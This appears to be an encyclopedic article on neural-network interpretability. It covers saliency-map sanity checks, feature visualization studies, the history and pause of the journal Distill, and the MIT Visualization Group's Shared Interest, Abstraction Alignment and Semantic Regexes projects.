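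In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change. Maps from plain gradients did, but those from the popular method Guided Backpropagation barely changed when the higher layers were random. The researchers also warned that when a method multiplies a gradient by the input, the outline of the input can dominate the map. The 2018 article computes attribution with a similar product, but on hidden layers, so the warning is a reason to check that method but does not refute it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that some of the failures may come from the test tasks rather than the saliency methods.

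Feature visualization helped people predict a neural network's activations, but ordinary photographs helped more, according to an experiment by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021). In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they asked people which of two photographs would strongly activate a part of GoogLeNet. People chose correctly 82 percent of the time when guided by the optimized images that feature visualization produces, and 92 percent when guided by ordinary photographs. Guessing would have given 50 percent.

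Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images help people understand what causes activations, because photographs may have a natural advantage when people make predictions about other photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, participants judged which of two patches of an image would change the activation more if covered. They were right 60 percent of the time without help, 68 percent with optimized images, and 66 to 67 percent with alternatives such as photographs, so the optimized images helped a little but had no real advantage over the alternatives.

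Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious problem in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They built networks that handled photographs normally but produced feature visualizations of whatever the researchers chose. They also found that ordinary, unmanipulated networks process optimized images very differently from natural ones. A convincing visualization can therefore be a poor guide to how a detector behaves on real photographs.

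These results weaken the case for one building block more than for the overall design. The 2018 article allows for other ways to illustrate a neuron, so a designer could put photographs in the semantic dictionary, or show both kinds of image for readers to compare.

By 2025–2026, much of the field had moved from studying single neurons in vision networks to studying features in language models, which are patterns spread across many neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* helped establish this approach. Sparse autoencoders, which express activations as combinations of a few learned features, are among the most popular methods, according to the interpretability company Goodfire. Matrix factorization has also returned. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, a variant of it outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering three families of language models.

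### *Distill*

Distill, the journal that published the article, formally launched in March 2017 with Olah and Carter as its founding editors, as steering committee member Michael Nielsen (2017) wrote on Y Combinator's blog at the time. They wanted a machine learning journal that used the web properly, with diagrams that readers could manipulate instead of static PDFs. Satyanarayan joined later, although reference sites sometimes list him as an editor-in-chief alongside them. In August 2018, the journal announced him as a new member of the editorial team, responsible for articles where machine learning meets visualization and HCI (Distill, 2018).

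*Distill* handled peer review through GitHub, a site for sharing and discussing code, and made the reviews of published articles public. Some articles included notebooks that let readers rerun an experiment in a browser without installing anything, which took far less effort than running a paper's code normally does. By August 2018, the journal had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2 percent of journals, though the editors admitted that the comparison was somewhat unfair to larger ones. More than 6,000 people had opened the notebooks, about 3 percent of those who viewed the articles that linked to them.

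*Distill* drew criticism for its closeness to Google. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018), Kent Anderson counted 21 Google employees among 26 authors and noted that three editors, including Satyanarayan, accounted for 12 author credits. According to Anderson, Satyanarayan became an editor in May 2018, two months after "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" appeared. A reply on downes.ca dismissed the critique as the view of a blog that speaks for publishers and pointed out that people already took *Distill* seriously.

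Popularity does not remove a conflict of interest, and Distill's editors acknowledged that social ties in a small field caused problems. Both founding editors co-wrote the 2018 article, which three reviewers assessed with Justin Gilmer as acting editor. This kept the authors out of the decision, but Gilmer also worked at Google Brain, so the decision was not independent of their employer.

The workload was a bigger threat to the journal. Few researchers can both do the science and design the graphics, so the volunteer editors coached authors, sometimes for 20 to 80 hours per article. They then had to accept or reject work they had helped create. In August 2018 the journal dropped its mentorship policy and set rules for appointing acting editors, but the strain continued.

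On 2 July 2021 the editorial team announced a one-year pause, which became indefinite. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, Distill (2021). They reported that several volunteers had burned out and that the founders had been mistaken in expecting a journal's name to earn academic credit for interactive articles. In the team's experience, open-minded institutions valued good articles wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by a journal like *Distill*. The main obstacle was the time and unusual mix of skills that each article required, which a journal could not supply at scale. The team recommended that authors publish such work on their own websites and kept *Distill*'s template free to use. Papers already under review could still proceed, and the journal's last issue is from September 2021.

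## Interpretability research in the MIT Visualization Group

Analysts who check an image classifier with saliency maps usually compare the maps with their own expectations by eye. If the model answers "dog" and the highlighted pixels cover the dog, the answer seems sound. This is slow, and an analyst who can look at only a few dozen of many thousands of images may pick unrepresentative ones. Satyanarayan's group at MIT has tried to quantify this comparison. The researchers record what people expect in a form software can use, score every case against it, and build interfaces for exploring the scores.

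Angie Boggust led the three main projects while she was Satyanarayan's doctoral student. Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research, a frequent co-author, worked on the first two.

### Comparing regions

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, compared two regions of the same input. The first, S, contains the pixels or words that a saliency method marks as important to the model. The second, G (for "ground truth"), contains those that a person has marked, such as a box around the object in a photograph. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, describe the overlap:

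- **Intersection over union (IoU)** = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the pixels in both regions divided by the pixels in at least one.
- **Ground truth coverage** = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the person's region that the model used.
- **Saliency coverage** = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the model's region that the person also marked.

Suppose a person marks 100 pixels as a tractor and the saliency map highlights 50, 40 of them on the tractor. Intersection over union (IoU) is 40/110, or 0.36, ground truth coverage is 40/100, or 0.40, and saliency coverage is 40/50, or 0.80. The model relied mostly on the tractor, but on less than half of it. In one of the project's photographs, the part important to the model was the tire.

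Combining the measures with whether the model was right gives eight patterns.

| Overlap | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

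"Sufficient context" describes cases where the model gets the right answer from something outside the object, as when it recognized a snowmobile from a helmet. The category is especially useful because an accuracy score doesn't reveal these cases. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist a model that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Some photographs contained artifacts beside the lesion. In this dataset the artifacts appeared only in benign images, so the model could use them to answer "benign". That shortcut would fail in a clinic, where the same artifacts can appear beside a cancer. The dermatologist tolerated a few such cases but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

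A second user, who had helped invent a saliency method for text, re-examined a set of beer reviews. The researcher quickly saw that the word "beautiful" alone could lead the model to predict a high score for appearance, and found human annotation errors that the original analysis had missed. Both sessions are encouraging, but each involved one person for 45 minutes or less, and neither compared *Shared Interest* with another way of choosing examples.

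The measures can also be used in reverse. A user marks any part of a photograph, and the software finds the classes whose saliency maps best match the marked area. In a photograph labeled "otterhound", marking a person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", so the model had information about objects other than the dog. The model had no class for hands, but marking one returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". The model may therefore rely on hands to recognize things people hold.

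Many saliency methods rate each pixel on a scale, so the analyst has to choose a cutoff before measuring overlap. Methods that mark smooth, continuous areas tend to get higher overlap scores than those that mark scattered pixels. Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable. *Saliency Cards* (2023), another project with Boggust and Strobelt, proposed standard documentation to help users choose among saliency methods. In 2024, Hyemin Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan combined the overlap scores into one number per model, which they called explanation alignment. They tested nearly 200 image classifiers, and the MIT Visualization Group reports that the number exposed biases and differences between nearly identical models.

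### Comparing relationships between concepts

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's uncertainty with an existing, human-written hierarchy of concepts to separate sensible mistakes from others, because overlapping regions do not show this difference. A driving system that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still behave safely, since both are vehicles, but mistaking a truck for the sky is much more dangerous.

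The method places the model's probability for each possible answer at the bottom of the hierarchy and adds these probabilities up level by level. If a model gives an image probabilities of 0.40 for oak, 0.35 for maple and 0.25 for shark, the next level up has 0.75 for "tree" and 0.25 for "fish". Most of the probability lies within one human category, although the model's top answer, oak, has only 0.40.

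To measure how much the hierarchy explains, the researchers use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. "Abstraction match" is the entropy at the lower level minus the entropy at the higher level, averaged over the cases of interest. The table uses base-2 logarithms, so entropy is in bits.

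| Model's output | Entropy of answers | Entropy one level up | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak 0.40, maple 0.35, willow 0.25 | 1.56 | 0 | 100% |
| Oak 0.40, maple 0.35, shark 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.81 | 48% |
| Oak 0.40, shark 0.35, motorcycle 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0% |

Ordinary confidence scores cannot distinguish these three cases. In the first, the model assigns a high probability to trees overall but splits it among different kinds of tree. In the third, its uncertainty is unrelated to the human categories.

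Boggust and colleagues first tried the method on an image classifier that was right 67.7 percent of the time. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes under "people" removed 74 percent of the uncertainty. But such confusion among related classes was not typical of the model's errors. The model settled on a single class or higher-level category in nearly half of all cases, but in only 18 percent of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread probability over at least four unrelated concepts.

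Some of the mismatches came from the hierarchy. The dataset's designers had given every category exactly five members, so they split vehicles into two groups with no clear meaning. They also put sharks with fish and whales with aquatic mammals, which is biologically correct but hard to learn from images 32 pixels wide in which the animals look alike.

The second case study looked at how specific language models' answers are. Existing tests compare one specific answer with one general one, such as "Alberta" and "Canada". Boggust's team used WordNet, a database of relationships between English words, to compare many more. For occupations, this expanded the test from two concepts to more than 1,500. Three language model experts tried the interface and saw that a model could give the wrong profession but the right general category, with all its probability on kinds of artist. One expert suggested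 using WordNet's hierarchy to improve answers, so that a model whose probability was split between "composer" and "photographer" could answer "artist".

The wider test also changed some of the benchmark results. In the original comparison, BERT-large, an older language model, gave the specific answer a higher probability than the general one for 42 percent of locations. That rose to 97 percent when the researchers compared all the more specific words with all the more general ones. They concluded that earlier tests had underestimated how often language models favor specific answers. That is too broad, because GPT-2's rate fell slightly for both locations and occupations. The new measure also compares only the most probable word from each group, which gives the larger group an advantage and may explain part of the change.

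The third study applied the method to a dataset instead of a model. Hospital staff label patients' notes with codes from an international classification of diseases, and developers use those labels to train automatic coding systems. Four medical coding experts examined 3,372 labeled notes using the classification's hierarchy of 21,116 concepts. They found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, so a model trained on the notes might do badly in a maternity clinic. They also found many "other" and "unspecified" codes, which a good coder would often replace after asking the doctor for details. The World Health Organization had already made codes more specific in the next edition, which supports the experts' judgment but also means the problem they found was already known.

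Across the language and medical studies, the researchers interviewed seven experts and did not compare the method with an alternative. The interviews show that specialists can use the method to find real problems, but not that it helps them find more problems or find them faster.

### Describing a language model's features

A language model can have many thousands of features, or patterns of activity, so researchers often use another language model to describe each feature in English, based on the texts that activate it. These descriptions can be long and vague, and they may differ for two features that do the same thing.

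Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced the English with a small structured language. Four of the six authors work at Apple, including Dominik Moritz, who also co-created Vega-Lite. They surveyed thousands of features and added a part to the language whenever a pattern kept recurring. They settled on three basic parts:

- **Symbol:** an exact string, so the symbol "color" matches only "color".
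- **Lexeme:** any form of a word, so the lexeme "color" also matches "colors" and "coloring".
- **Field:** any member of a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue".

Users can put parts in sequence, offer alternatives, make a part optional, or limit a pattern to a context. With a political context, for example, a pattern can match "Green Party" but not "green apple". A complete description might be:

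`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

This expression matches any time followed by "p.m.". Like Vega-Lite, the approach has a few parts that combine in many ways, but here a language model usually writes the expression and a person reads it.

To test accuracy, the researchers described 100 features per layer in each of three collections, one from GPT-2 Small and two from Google's Gemma 2. They compared descriptions in their structured language with English ones generated by two common methods, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write and grade them all. Boggust and colleagues concluded that the structured descriptions were as accurate as the English ones. The evidence is strongest for "clarity", which measures how well text written from a description activates the feature. On clarity, the structured descriptions were statistically no worse than English, within a 5 percent margin, in all three collections.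 The researchers showed the same on two other measures, but in only one collection each. They did not show it on the remaining three measures, though that doesn't mean the structured descriptions were worse.

The advantages in length and consistency are easier to see. To measure consistency, the researchers generated five descriptions of each feature from different text samples and checked how often the descriptions were identical.

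| Description method | Median length (characters) | Identical descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regex | 41 | 33.6% |
| English, from lists of words with activation scores | 55 | 12.2% |
| English, from passages with the active words marked | 139 | 0.0% |

Consistent descriptions help researchers find duplicate features. Two features in Gemma responded to the word "Advertisement" and got the same structured description but different English ones. Researchers can also compare whole layers by counting the parts in each structured description. In both models, the descriptions for later layers had more parts and used more fields, which agrees with earlier evidence that later layers represent more complex concepts.

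Twenty-four AI experts then used the descriptions of 12 GPT-2 features to write, for each description, three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. The researchers ran the phrases through the model and measured the gap between the feature's highest activation on the first three phrases and its activation on the fourth. Participants did as well or better with the structured description for 9 of the 12 features. One person took the English description of the "p.m." feature to mean any evening time and left out "p.m.", whereas everyone who saw the structured version included it.

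The structured descriptions were sometimes too brief. One feature responded to days of the week inside full sentences, but its structured description led many people to write just "Monday", which activated it only slightly. The researchers had chosen features for which both descriptions were accurate, so the study shows how well people understand accurate descriptions but doesn't test how well they would notice inaccurate ones.

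### Agreement and faithfulness

A model can appear to agree with people without reasoning as they do. This is a serious problem for *Shared Interest* because saliency maps have known faults. If a saliency method only traced the outlines of objects, its maps would overlap heavily with human annotations whatever the model was doing. Boggust and colleagues acknowledged that the saliency method's faults carry over to their measures. They argued that faithfulness is a separate problem from theirs, since even a perfect map explains only one case at a time, and that users can switch to better methods as they appear. That justifies building the tool, but a high score is still no more trustworthy than the saliency map used to compute it.

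*Abstraction Alignment* uses the model's outputs instead of saliency maps, but the outputs do not show how the model reached them. A model might confuse oaks with maples because it recognizes both as trees or because both usually appear against the sky, and its score would be the same in either case. Boggust and colleagues call the outputs a proxy for the model's internal concepts and recommend that future versions examine the internals directly. They also note that the method reveals little when a model is confident and correct, because there is no confusion to analyze.

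*Semantic Regexes* comes closest to a direct test. For one of its measures, the researchers strengthened or suppressed a feature and checked whether the model's text changed as the description predicted. They did not establish that their language was as good as English on this measure, among others.

There is also a risk of penalizing a model for correct but unfamiliar reasoning. The dermatologist saw cases where the model used the skin around the lesion as well as the lesion. A strict reading of the scores would count this against the model. But cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge, and the dermatologist wondered whether the model was detecting changes that doctors miss. *Abstraction Alignment* says that when a model groups sharks with whales, the user should decide whether biology or appearance matters for the task, and may change the hierarchy. It adds that a model with different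 but complementary concepts might be a better collaborator than one that thinks like its user.

These replies work well if a low score is a reason to look more closely, but less well if the score becomes a grade. In their 2024 measure, for instance, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan treat agreement with people as a sign that a model is right "for the right reasons", which assumes that the human reasons are the right ones. *Abstraction Alignment* raises the related concern that formal hierarchies leave out tacit knowledge and disagreements among experts, so training models to match them could reinforce the views of whoever wrote the hierarchies.

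### Agency, generative AI and safety

Satyanarayan has worked on the social side of these questions with the anthropologist Graham Jones. Their 2025 article *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, written with Shai Satran, proposes combining interpretability with linguistic anthropology, the study of how language and culture shape each other. The article analyzes a conversation between a person and a chatbot and suggests studying how language models represent cultural patterns internally. It proposes three topics: relativity (how language relates to thought), variation (how speech differs among groups and situations), and indexicality (how a way of speaking signals identity or social context). Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan hope this work will help developers build models that suit people with different cultures and styles of speech. The article makes a theoretical case for the new field and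 does not test its ideas on a model's internals.

Satyanarayan's broader standard for judging AI is agency, which also guides the group's work on charts. In *Intelligence as Agency*, Satyanarayan and Jones (2024) apply this standard to generative AI by asking whether a system empowers or constrains human action, which is a different question from how well it performs a task. For example, an AI-written chart caption could be accurate and still limit a blind reader, just as captions written by people do. At an MIT symposium in May 2025, Satyanarayan spoke about using language models to generate descriptions that let blind and low-vision people analyze data interactively.

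The same standard applies to people who make charts. With Arjun Srinivasan and Vidya Setlur, he developed Pluto, a tool for writing text and designing charts together. When a user starts a sentence and selects part of a chart, Pluto suggests ways to continue the sentence. It can also suggest using a sentence as a title or a note on the chart. In a preliminary study, people found the suggestions most useful for getting started. Users still choose what deserves attention, though a suggested sentence can influence that choice.

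Satyanarayan told MIT News in 2025 that with generative AI, "this question of agency applies to all of us", and asked how people can make sure "we haven't lost the parts of the work we find most interesting". Keeping a human in charge is not enough to ensure this, because a designer who spends all day approving finished charts still has control but may have lost the most interesting part of the job.

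*Semantic Regexes* argues that understanding a model's features helps researchers predict its behavior and intervene to keep it safe. Boggust and colleagues also suggest that future description languages could be designed to expose features relevant to safety. But the group generally uses "alignment" to mean similarity between a model's concepts or reasoning and people's. AI safety researchers often use it to mean that a system pursues the goals people intend, and a model that organizes its concepts exactly as people do could still pursue a harmful goal.
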